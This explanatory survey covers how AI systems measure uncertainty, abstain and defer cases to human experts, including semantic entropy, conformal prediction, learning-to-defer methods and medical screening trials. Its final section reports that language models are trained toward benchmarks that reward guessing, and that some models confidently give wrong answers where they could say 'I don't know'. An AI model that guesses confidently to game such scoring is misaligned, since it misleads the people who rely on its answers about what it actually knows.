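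Edeling and Coveney also tried the method on a model that writes molecular structures one character at a time. Varying three combinations of weights cut the number of valid structures from 8,692 to 4,435 out of 10,000. The drop shows how sensitive the model is to its weights but does not identify which molecules are wrong. Highfield, who has written with Coveney, notes that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

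### Disagreement among repeated answers

A language model can express the same answer in many ways. It splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so each exact wording may look doubtful even when the meaning is certain. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured uncertainty over meanings. Their method puts the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A language model or a smaller specialized program then compares the answers and groups two together if each implies the other. In its simplest version, if a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the *semantic entropy* is

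$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

One of their examples is a question about which protein the drug sotorasib targets. If six of ten answers name KRAS G12C, the correct target, and four name KRAS G12D, the semantic entropy is 0.67, compared with zero if all ten agree.

Farquhar and colleagues scored semantic entropy by the chance that it would give a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, a measure called AUROC. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings. It needed no labeled examples of errors, yet it outperformed a detector trained on labeled examples, especially when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training examples.

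Sampling increases the computing the method needs by five to ten times, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026). The paper also describes a successor that needs less computing because it estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal state in a single run. Another successor replaces the strict grouping of answers with degrees of similarity. Strict grouping can cause false alarms. For example, Farquhar and colleagues' method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers about when a television service launched.

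A more serious weakness is that a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. Farquhar and colleagues said their method would not catch such errors, and later tests suggest that these errors are common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) found that standard semantic entropy scored only 0.48 to 0.62 on GPT-5.4 across seven datasets. All the sampled answers had the same meaning on 39% to 99% of the questions that models got wrong, depending on the dataset. No dataset had more than 200 questions, and grouping answers by a numerical measure of similarity instead of mutual implication may have lowered the scores.

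Pawar and colleagues had more success with an uncertainty measure based on the probabilities of individual words and word fragments in the same sampled answers. On GPT-5.4 it beat standard semantic entropy on all seven datasets, scoring from 0.56 to 0.81. It still missed many confident errors. When every sample gave the same wrong meaning, the measured uncertainty was lower than for a typical right answer in 21% to 56% of cases, depending on the dataset.

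Unreliability is also harder to detect in long answers, because a false statement makes related false statements more likely. If a model has wrongly written that a chemist worked in Vienna, it may confidently name a Viennese laboratory in the next sentence. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first fabricated claim in a series with those immediately after it. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for the largest models. For long reports, it would be safer to check each claim separately, without showing the checker the preceding text.

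### Unfamiliar inputs and separate checkers

A model can be confident about an object that it has never seen before, such as a vial with a new kind of stopper. One remedy is to measure how far the input lies from the nearest training examples, and some scientific simulations use such a test to decide when to call a slower, more exact method. Other tests use the network's scores. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 14.0 and 10.5 give the same 97% as scores of 4.0 and 0.5. The *energy score* keeps the information that softmax discards:

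$$\text{energy} = -\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The energy is about −14 for the first pair and −4 for the second. A higher energy means that no answer scored well, which suggests an unfamiliar input. This test adds almost no computation. Another test, ODIN, flattens the probabilities and then alters the input slightly to raise the model's confidence, which tends to rise more for familiar inputs. ODIN needs extra computation for every image.

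Tests for unfamiliar inputs detect different problems from a confidence threshold. On Nguyen Hong and colleagues' chest X-rays, the confidence threshold rejected 35 ambiguous images and no unfamiliar ones, while ODIN rejected 14 unfamiliar images and no ambiguous ones. Each also caught five outright failures. Used alone, a test for unfamiliar inputs can be poor at predicting errors. On the head scans, the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.2174 with the energy score and 0.0334 with ordinary confidence. A vial with a redesigned label is unfamiliar but easy to judge, and a hairline crack may look like thousands of harmless scratches in the training data.

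A separate checker can catch confident errors if it has evidence that the first model lacked, but a second language model reading the first one's answer may have none. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the entropy a second model assigns to a text measures that model's own uncertainty and may be a poor guide to the first model's. If both models learned the same mistake, the check takes extra computation and gives false reassurance.

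Some checkers compare an answer with a source document by converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that such a checker raised no false alarms on one dataset but flagged every faithful answer on another as a hallucination. In the second dataset, 87% of the hallucinations were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences, which stayed close to the source in meaning but got a fact wrong. A checker that performs well on crude errors may therefore fail when a better model makes subtler ones.

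Checks based on fixed rules are more predictable, but each detects only the errors its rules cover. The molecule model in Edeling and Coveney's experiment passes its output to RDKit, a chemistry program that tests whether a string of characters describes a chemically valid structure. Passing this test does not mean that anyone could make the molecule or that it would work as a drug.

### From a score to a guarantee

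A raw score of 0.97 or an entropy of 0.67 does not say how often the system will be wrong. *Conformal prediction* uses past cases to turn almost any score into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. In the common "split" version, the designer keeps some labeled cases out of training and uses them only for calibration. With 99 such cases and a 10% error target, the steps are:

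1. Run the trained model on all 99 cases. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new case, list every answer whose own score is 0.70 or less. These are the answers to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%.
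4. If the list contains one answer, accept it. If it contains more than one, abstain or defer.

The system answers "sound" for a vial with a 97% probability of being sound, but if the probabilities are 60% and 40%, it gives both answers and the vial goes to the inspector.

The 90th score is the right one because the new case makes 100 cases in all. If the new case comes from the same process as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the list contains the right answer. In general, with n calibration cases and an error target α, the designer takes the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce many lists with more than one answer.

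The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 cases, the true rate for a particular factory would usually be between about 83% and 95%. Papers on conformal prediction call this rate "coverage", which is a different meaning from the one used so far.

The most common misreading is to treat the error target as the error rate among accepted cases. Suppose the target is 5% and the system accepts 80% of vials. Out of 1,000 vials, the guarantee allows 50 lists that lack the right answer. The 200 vials that went to the inspector had both answers on their lists, so none of those lists can be wrong. All 50 errors can therefore fall among the 800 accepted vials:

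$$\frac{50}{800} = 6.25\%$$

If the system accepted only 40% of vials, the same target would allow an error rate of 12.5% among them. The guarantee also allows errors to occur in the cases that matter most. Cracks are so rare that a system could release every vial unchecked and still meet the target.

### Limiting errors among accepted cases

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method deals with the first of these problems by bounding selective risk directly. It counts the errors among labeled cases with confidence above a candidate threshold, then calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. It uses the lowest threshold for which this upper limit is below the target.

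In the invented vial data, the 0.90 threshold produced 12 wrong decisions out of 850, or 1.4%. The upper limit on the true error rate, at 95% confidence, is 2.3%, so the threshold fails the factory's 2% tolerance. The 0.99 threshold produced 2 errors in 600 and passes, with an upper limit of about 1.0%. The factory could also test more vials. If it examined 4,000 and the error rate at 0.90 stayed the same, the upper limit for that threshold would fall to about 1.8%.

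Trying many thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck, so the method divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistake among the attempts. If the factory tried three thresholds, the upper limit at 0.99 would rise from about 1.0% to 1.3%.

*Conformal risk control*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, extends conformal prediction to other kinds of loss. Doku gives the share of positive cases missed as an example, and a drug factory would care about that figure more than about average accuracy. Suppose the factory has 999 vials that it knows to be defective and wants to release no more than 1% of defective vials. It makes the release rule stricter until

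$$\frac{\text{defective vials released} + 1}{999 + 1} \le 0.01$$

The rule may therefore release at most 9 of the 999. The extra 1 allows for the next vial, which the factory has not yet seen. This limit also holds on average over calibration sets. A factory with few known defects would have to set a looser target. With 49 defective vials, for example, even a rule that released none of them could support only a 2% limit.

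The method requires a loss that never rises as the policy becomes more cautious. The number of wrong decisions per 1,000 vials meets this condition, because sending more vials to the inspector cannot add to the system's own errors. Selective risk can rise, because abstaining also removes right answers. Learn then Test, a related method by the same group, handles such losses by testing each threshold separately, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv do.

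Raising the confidence threshold never raises selective risk if the system meets the condition in Doku's Confidence Gate Theorem, that it is no more accurate in any band of confidence than on the cases above that band. A confidence signal can rank cases correctly in this way and still save very little work. In Doku's test on hospital records, a system that assigned patients to types of care met the condition at every threshold, but it was only 34.8% accurate when it decided every case. To reach 93.0% accuracy, it had to leave 97% of cases to people.

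### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. When glare makes the camera confidently misjudge 40 intact vials in every 1,000, the conformal list for each of them contains only the wrong answer, so a 10% error rate could rise to 14%. Selective risk at the 0.90 threshold also rises to 6.1%, far above the 2.3% upper limit. The limit on missed defects would still hold, because the glare affects only intact vials. It would fail if a new supplier's glass developed cracks too fine for the camera to detect.

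Learned predictors of error also lose accuracy on new data. Doku trained a classifier to identify the film ratings that a model would predict badly. Its AUROC was about 0.71 on the training data but 0.61 to 0.62 on later ratings or on new users and films. Nguyen Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a change in conditions could make their learned policy perform worse too.

Doku separates two causes of uncertainty for which abstaining has different effects. When a system has too few observations, as with a new user, the number of past observations is a useful guide to when to abstain. Abstaining on the least-observed quarter of such cases lowered the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. When people's tastes have changed, the count can mislead because a long history may reflect preferences they no longer have. On later ratings, abstaining on 10% of cases helped slightly, but abstaining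 on more made the error larger than not abstaining at all.

Recalibrating the threshold on recent ratings did not solve the problem. The average error was 1.032 with recalibration and 1.028 without it. A count of past ratings cannot show whether a person's taste has changed, at any threshold. Combining the count with a measure of how recent the ratings were did not help either, because the count dominated the combined signal. Recency worked better alone. This evidence comes from one dataset of film ratings, but a factory could face the same problem if its confidence signal reflected years of photographs taken under the old lamp.

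Some newer conformal methods adjust their cutoff continually as errors appear. They can restore a guaranteed average error rate under gradual change, but most need the right answers soon after each decision. The drug company that used AI to grade deviations discovered the AI's errors only after several months, so such a method would have had no errors to adjust to until then. A test for unfamiliar inputs can raise an alarm without the right answers, so it is a useful addition even if it predicts individual errors poorly.

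### Who bears the remaining errors?

Abstaining can improve a system's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some of the people it serves. The figures below are invented and describe a diagnostic system used on 1,000 patients from two groups.

| | Patients | Errors if the system always answers | Patients decided with a threshold | Errors among those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 80 (10%) | 700 | 21 (3%) |
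| Group B | 200 | 40 (20%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |
| All | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 800 | 46 (5.75%) |

The threshold cuts the overall error rate by more than half. But in group B, the error rate among decided cases rises from 20% to 25%, and half the group has to wait for a doctor, compared with an eighth of group A. This happens because the model is most confident in its group B answers when they are wrong, perhaps because it learned mainly from group A. Doku's condition holds for the patients as a whole but fails within group B, so the overall figures would not reveal the problem.

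Casacuberta and Kanade, in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, cite earlier work that found such widening gaps, and propose a method with guarantees for many groups at once. The groups can overlap, so one patient may be both a woman and over 70. The method starts from a predictor that is calibrated overall and has little average error within each group, including on the finer divisions that the theory requires. It then abstains whenever the predicted probability is neither close to 0 nor close to 1. Casacuberta and Kanade prove that total error stays below a chosen limit ε, and that the system abstains on each group only slightly more often than the best rule for that group from a fixed family of abstaining rules.

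The error guarantee is much weaker for small groups. If a group makes up a share s of the population, the chance that the system's set of possible answers includes the right one is at least

$$1-\frac{\varepsilon}{s}$$

With ε at 1%, the formula guarantees 95% for a group that makes up 20% of the population, 50% for a group that makes up 2%, and nothing for a group that makes up 1%. A designer can strengthen these guarantees by choosing a smaller ε, but the system will then abstain more often.

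A predictor that meets a stricter calibration standard can also serve users who weigh errors and abstentions differently, without retraining. If an abstention counts a tenth as much as an error, the system abstains when the predicted probability of disease is between 0.1 and 0.9. If it counts 0.3 times as much for a patient who has the disease and 0.1 times as much for one who does not, the range becomes 0.125 to 0.75. In one test with the first weighting, the general predictor decided 22% of cases and had an average loss of 0.088, while a model trained specifically for that weighting decided 2.3% and had an average loss of 0.098. Casacuberta and Kanade ran their tests on synthetic data, so the size of the benefit for real patients is unknown.

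Checking for unequal treatment is difficult when groups are small. Dai and colleagues tested a standard estimate of the worst calibration error in any group by applying it to the exact probabilities, which have no calibration error. The estimate was still above zero because chance variation in the outcomes looked like miscalibration. A hospital that checks dozens of small groups should therefore expect chance alone to make some of them look badly served, and will need more cases from those groups to find out which problems are real.

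## How does a system decide who should take over?

If a system defers whenever its own confidence is low, whoever receives the case may do no better. For example, an inspector may not see a crack so fine that the camera can barely detect it.

*Learning to defer* replaces the confidence threshold with a comparison. Let q be the probability that the model's best answer is right on a particular case, and a the probability that the expert would be right on it. If an error costs E whoever makes it and a review costs c, deferring is cheaper when

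$$(1-a)E + c < (1-q)E \;\Longleftrightarrow\; a-q > \frac{c}{E}$$

If the expert is never wrong, a is 1 and the rule reduces to Chow's rule, with the cost of abstaining equal to the price of a review.

If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, a review is worthwhile only when the inspector's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than 5 percentage points. The table applies this rule to three kinds of vial, using invented accuracies, and compares it with a confidence threshold of 0.80.

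| Kind of vial | Model right | Inspector right | Confidence threshold | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line at the edge of the photograph | 60% | 90% | Defer | Defer |
| Possible very fine crack | 70% | 60% | Defer | Accept |
| New style of stopper | 90% | 99% | Accept | Defer |

With 100 vials of each kind, both policies send 200 vials to the inspector, but the threshold leads to 60 wrong decisions and the deferral rule to 41. If the inspector checked all 300, there would be 51 wrong decisions.

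The value of *a* has to be specific to the case, because a system that knew only that the inspector is right on 83% of these vials overall would make the same choices as the threshold. The expert may also have evidence that the model lacks. For example, the inspector can tilt a vial under the light. An expert can therefore outperform even the best possible model, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick note in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

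### Training the model and the rule together

Nobody knows *a* for a new case, so the system has to estimate it from past cases for which it has both the right answer and the expert's answer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel did this in 2018 and improved on the accuracy and fairness of a fixed rejection rule. However, *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) reports that their loss function was inconsistent.

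A *loss* is the quantity that training tries to minimize. The natural choice here is the number of wrong decisions, counting the model's errors on cases it keeps and the expert's errors on cases it passes on. But training works by small adjustments, and most of them leave that count unchanged, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust. Researchers therefore minimize a smoother substitute. The substitute is *consistent* if minimizing it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, also produces the deferral rule with the fewest errors. With an inconsistent loss, training can minimize the loss and still produce a worse rule, such as one that sends the very fine cracks to the inspector, and more data would not help.

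Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published the first consistent loss for problems with more than two answers in 2020. Their system learns to predict and to defer at the same time. It gives a score to every possible answer and one more score to deferring, and softmax converts the scores into shares s that add up to one. The loss on each training case is

$$-\ln s_{\text{right answer}} - [\text{expert was right}]\,\ln s_{\text{defer}}$$

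where the bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term favors a larger share for the right answer. The second favors a larger share for deferring, but only on cases where the expert was right. A designer can account for the expert's fee by giving the second term less weight.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that, with unlimited data, each share settles at the matching probability divided by 1 + a. For the very fine cracks, the model's two answers have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the inspector is right with probability a = 0.60. Dividing each by 1.6 gives shares of 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38. The model's preferred answer has the largest share, so the system keeps the case, as the rule requires.

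### Several experts

With several experts, the system compares the chance that its own best answer is right with the chance that the expert most likely to be right is correct. The 2020 loss extends to this case by adding one term for every expert who was right. The extended loss remains consistent, but it can cause *underfitting*, where the model learns its own task badly. Montreuil and colleagues credit Narasimhan and colleagues with finding this problem for single experts in 2022, and Liu and colleagues with showing in 2026 that even redundant experts can cause it.

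Suppose the factory employs ten inspectors, each right on 60% of the very fine cracks. Each share is now the probability divided by 7 (1 plus ten times 0.60), so the model's best answer gets 0.100 and each inspector gets 0.086. The model's answer still correctly ranks first, but its lead has shrunk from 0.063 to 0.014, so a small error in training can reverse the order. Training also gives more weight to cases that many inspectors get right. If all ten are right about a vial, the loss has eleven terms, and training on that vial stops raising the share of the right answer once that share reaches one-eleventh.

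PiCCE, the repair by Liu and colleagues, rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert in each case. This limits the loss to two terms, but Montreuil and colleagues prove that it also lowers the score of every other correct expert. An expert's small early lead can therefore grow, and the system may stop using a specialist who is the best judge of a rare defect.

Their own repair separates the two kinds of estimate. One part of the network divides probability among the possible answers, and a separate output for each expert estimates that expert's chance of being right. For the very fine cracks, these outputs would settle at 0.70 for the model's answer and 0.60 for each inspector, however many inspectors there were. In simulations, the method kept rare specialists in use. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, it beat the 2020 loss in all 36 matched comparisons. These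 results are good evidence that the repair fixes the training problem, but they don't show how much a hospital or factory would gain.

### Choosing an expert without training

All these methods need a lot of expert labels. Bary and colleagues avoid training a deferral rule by starting from a conformal predictor's list of possible answers. If the list has more than one answer, the system chooses the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart. Suppose the list for a vial contains "crack" and "scratch". One inspector might be right on 95% of all vials but only 75% of the time when choosing between those two. A colleague who is right on 88% of all vials but 92% of the time on that choice should get the vial.

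Bary and colleagues tested this on photographs of animals and vehicles, which 2,571 people had labeled, and on images of skin lesions, for which they simulated the experts. The ranges in the table cover three models.

| Policy | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: share deferred | Skin lesions: accuracy | Skin lesions: share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91.4–93.2% | 0% | 81.2–83.9% | 0% |
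| Best expert alone | 99.0% | 100% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Learned deferral, starting from a trained model | 99.6% | 100% | 89.2–90.2% | 7–15% |
| Method without training | 99.2–99.5% | 49–64% | 89.6–90.8% | 32–39% |

On the photographs, the method used 1,500 labels per expert, and learned deferral used 50,000. Learned deferral needed somewhere between 11,000 and 26,000 labels per expert before it reliably did better, and few factories could collect that many from each inspector.

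The method also assumes that an expert is equally good on every case of the same type, so it can't learn that an inspector misses cracks only near the stopper. Nor does it check whether the chosen expert is better than the model. If every inspector is poor at judging very fine cracks, the system still defers those vials whenever its list has two answers. Bary and colleagues reduce this problem by tuning the error target for the highest overall accuracy, but that adjusts all cases together. The lack of a case-by-case comparison may partly explain why the method deferred so many skin lesions, although they attribute the difference to learned deferral having a better underlying model.

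### CoDoC and medical screening

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually can't retrain it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed a system called CoDoC to work within this limit, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease, but it doesn't use the image.

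CoDoC uses these records to estimate how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, separately for sick and healthy patients. The hospital decides how much a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm. CoDoC then defers to the clinicians at scores where they have the advantage, typically those in the middle of the range. It smooths the estimates across neighboring scores because a rule fitted to a few cases may depend on chance. On an American set of mammograms with only 26 cancers available for tuning, the smoothed rule did better on new cases than a direct search for the best thresholds.

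The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the British program, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC could defer to this whole process, it detected about as many cancers as the process alone and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, but in their main results the share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, which implies a reduction of about 20%.

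They also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using records from 23,954 people in Dhaka. All five systems were more accurate than the radiologists. Even so, deferring some cases to radiologists reduced false positives for three of the systems by 5% to 15%, so an expert who is less accurate on average can still be worth consulting.

Deferral did not improve results for the other two systems. To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues let the rule use up to ten separate deferral ranges and trained it on the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage. The rule still brought almost no improvement, so no rule based only on those models' scores could have helped much. A factory could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

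Deferral is useful when a model and an expert are better at different cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis of the liver, while the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. A system that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

The CoDoC results come from old records, and Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) say in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that nobody tested it in a working clinic. The clinicians in those records did not know that a machine would select their cases, and people may judge a case differently when they know this. No prospective trial of CoDoC appears to have followed, but two large trials have tested related policies.

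In a Spanish trial, 31,301 women had mammograms between March 2022 and January 2024. AI cleared the low-risk mammograms alone, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The Institut National du Cancer, France's cancer agency, reports that this reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% compared with standard double reading of the same women's mammograms. It also detected 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The trial is strong evidence that AI can take over many low-risk cases. However, it used a fixed risk cutoff and did not estimate whether a radiologist would do better on each case, so it doesn't test the deferral rule.

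The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-assisted screening or ordinary double reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists advice. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) reports 12% fewer cancers appearing between screenings, without more false positives. Because a radiologist still read every mammogram, MASAI tested how to distribute radiologists' attention but did not test when the software could work without them.

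### Deferring to a machine, or with advice

The expert can also be a larger model, in which case a is its chance of being right and c is mostly the price of computing. The two models may make the same mistakes, so the larger one's higher average accuracy is not enough to justify paying for it on every case that is difficult for the smaller one.

An instrument can add evidence that neither model had. HealthDay's *AI-OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) describes a trial in 276 patients with suspected diabetic swelling at the center of the retina. AI analyzed a scan of the retina's layers as a second screening step before referral. This was no worse than standard practice by the trial's criterion and could reduce unnecessary referrals.

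A system can also choose what information to send with the case. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, a language model classifies disorders from medical reports and passes uncertain cases to people with guidance attached, which a pilot study found effective. The guidance may affect the person's judgment, so a record of how well they perform without it may not predict how well they perform with it.

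*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the deferral rule to cover this choice. The system picks the combination of expert and advice that minimizes the sum of the expected cost of errors, the expert's fee and the price of the advice. In the invented example below, an error costs 1, a senior inspector charges 0.05, a junior inspector charges 0.02 and a magnified side view costs 0.03.

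| Choice | Chance of error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Senior inspector alone | 8% | 0.13 |
| Senior inspector with side view | 7% | 0.15 |
| Junior inspector alone | 15% | 0.17 |
| Junior inspector with side view | 4% | 0.09 |

A system that chose the inspector first and the advice afterwards would select the senior inspector without the side view, at 0.13. It would find the option with the lower figure if it considered both together.

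This setting also shows how easily a reasonable-looking loss can be inconsistent. One natural design multiplies a smooth loss for choosing the expert by another for choosing the advice. In one version, training ranks each expert by twice the square root of the product of the costs with and without advice. Suppose one expert has a cost of 0.10 alone and 0.90 with advice, and another has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert alone, but the formula gives 0.60 for that expert and 0.40 for the other. Training therefore picks the second expert, at twice the cost, because the formula includes the first expert's high cost with advice, an option the system would never use.

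### Experts who tire, improve or leave

An expert's accuracy can change within a morning. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If the vial inspector's accuracy on lines at the edge of the photograph fell from 90% to 63% during a shift, the inspector's advantage over the model would shrink from 30 points to 3. The system should then stop deferring those vials to the inspector.

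Mou and colleagues built a system that uses when a case arrives in the working session and whether the expert was right on earlier deferred cases. They tested it on the collection of photographs that Bary and colleagues used, with simulated experts whose accuracy curves matched those of three real people. Average accuracy was higher than with a system that ignored time, rising from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. The gains were similar when they replayed the people's actual answers, although the smallest could not be distinguished from chance.

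Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Withholding all feedback on whether the expert had been right reduced performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. A factory might therefore get much of the benefit by tracking the time since the inspector's last break. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, such as during a temporary drop in accuracy.

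The system receives an expert's results only on the cases it defers to that expert. If it stops deferring to a tired inspector, it gets no evidence of when the inspector has recovered. The same problem affects a trainee who was once worse than the model and has since improved. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to collect evidence. They also warn that employers could use these accuracy records to monitor individual workers.

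A system can plan for an expert's fatigue instead of only reacting to it. The method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* accounts for the workload that each deferral adds, so it can save an expert's attention for later cases. It also worked with simulated experts whose fatigue followed patterns absent from its training.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, deal with experts who join or leave while the system is running. For each case, the system sees who is available, chooses an expert or answers itself, and learns only whether that choice was right. The researchers measure *regret*, the system's total cost minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Over T cases, their limit on regret grows in proportion to

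$$T^{2/3}$$

The upper limit on average regret per case is inversely proportional to the cube root of T, the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. Under a more favorable condition, it takes four times as many.

The system sometimes chooses at random among all its options, including its own possible answers, to keep learning about each one. That may be acceptable when recommending films, but a drug factory can't release vials at random to learn from the results. The factory could limit the random choices to extra reviews, but it would then learn less about the model.

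### Sparse records and changed conditions

Even when an expert's accuracy is stable, there may be too few records to measure it precisely. Suppose an inspector has judged 20 vials that might have very fine cracks and was right about 18. The inspector's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If the model is 80% accurate on such vials, 20 judgments are too few to show whether the inspector or the model should decide.

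One remedy is to combine a thin record with a fuller one. Montreuil and colleagues' paper on advice uses a reference expert whose answers are available for every past case. Say the reference expert is wrong on 20% of cases. A rarely used combination of expert and advice is wrong on 10% of the cases that the reference expert gets right, and on 60% of those the reference expert gets wrong. Its overall error rate is then

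$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.20$$

Only the 10% and 60% rates have to come from the thin record, so the estimate is steadier than one based on that record alone, provided each rate is similar across cases.

A change in conditions can make both the model's confidence and the inspector's track record unreliable, as might happen if the vial factory switched from clear to amber glass. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system in a changing environment should switch between deferral policies rather than rely on one. Their two methods choose the policy by estimating epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. The factory might compare the model with the inspector on clear glass, but send every amber vial to the inspector until it has enough labeled examples.

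In tests on fraud detection, both methods outperformed the best existing ones. Both can also work with limited reviewer time and few recorded human decisions. Switching helps only if the uncertainty estimate rises when conditions change. The estimate might not have risen when glare from the new lamp made the camera misclassify intact vials with high confidence.

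## Do language models say when they do not know?

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know" instead of an answer. A factory or laboratory could then send the question to a person, without training a separate rule for deferring. This works only if the model abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong, and current models differ widely in how often they do. On a test of difficult facts in autumn 2026, one leading model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, and another did so on 4%.

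### Where the wrong answers come from

Language models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that this stage would produce false statements even if every sentence in the training data were true. Their proof turns the model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The classifier's test consists half of true statements and half of random false ones. When false statements far outnumber true ones, as they do for birthdays, the model's rate of false output is at least roughly

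$$2 \times (\text{share of statements the classifier gets wrong})$$

Spelling follows patterns, so the classifier makes few mistakes and the model rarely misspells words. Because birthdays follow no pattern, the classifier gets about half the statements wrong for people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. The formula then implies that nearly every birthday the model states for these people is false. Kalai and colleagues also extend an earlier result about facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

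The result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match how often statements occur in the training text. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would violate this assumption and make no errors. False answers are therefore not inevitable, and later training could teach a model to abstain.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to do this because developers optimize models for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that abstains has none. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above one that has the same knowledge but abstains when unsure.

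*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first because it got two more questions right per hundred, but it also gave 49 more wrong answers per hundred, almost three times as many as the other model.

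### Scoring with a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose to change the scoring of the main tests and to state the new rule in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, answering earns on average

$$q-(1-q)k$$

which is above zero only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence target t, the test sets k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives

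$$k=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is Chow's rule expressed as exam scoring. The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence. A target of zero is ordinary accuracy scoring.

| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if 60% sure | Score if 80% sure | Score if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
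| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% confident in its answer should give it when the target is 0.75 and abstain when the target is 0.9. If the examiner doesn't state the target, the model has no basis for choosing between the two. Stating it also lets the examiner ask the same question under several targets and check that the model answers less often as the target, and with it the penalty for a wrong answer, rises.

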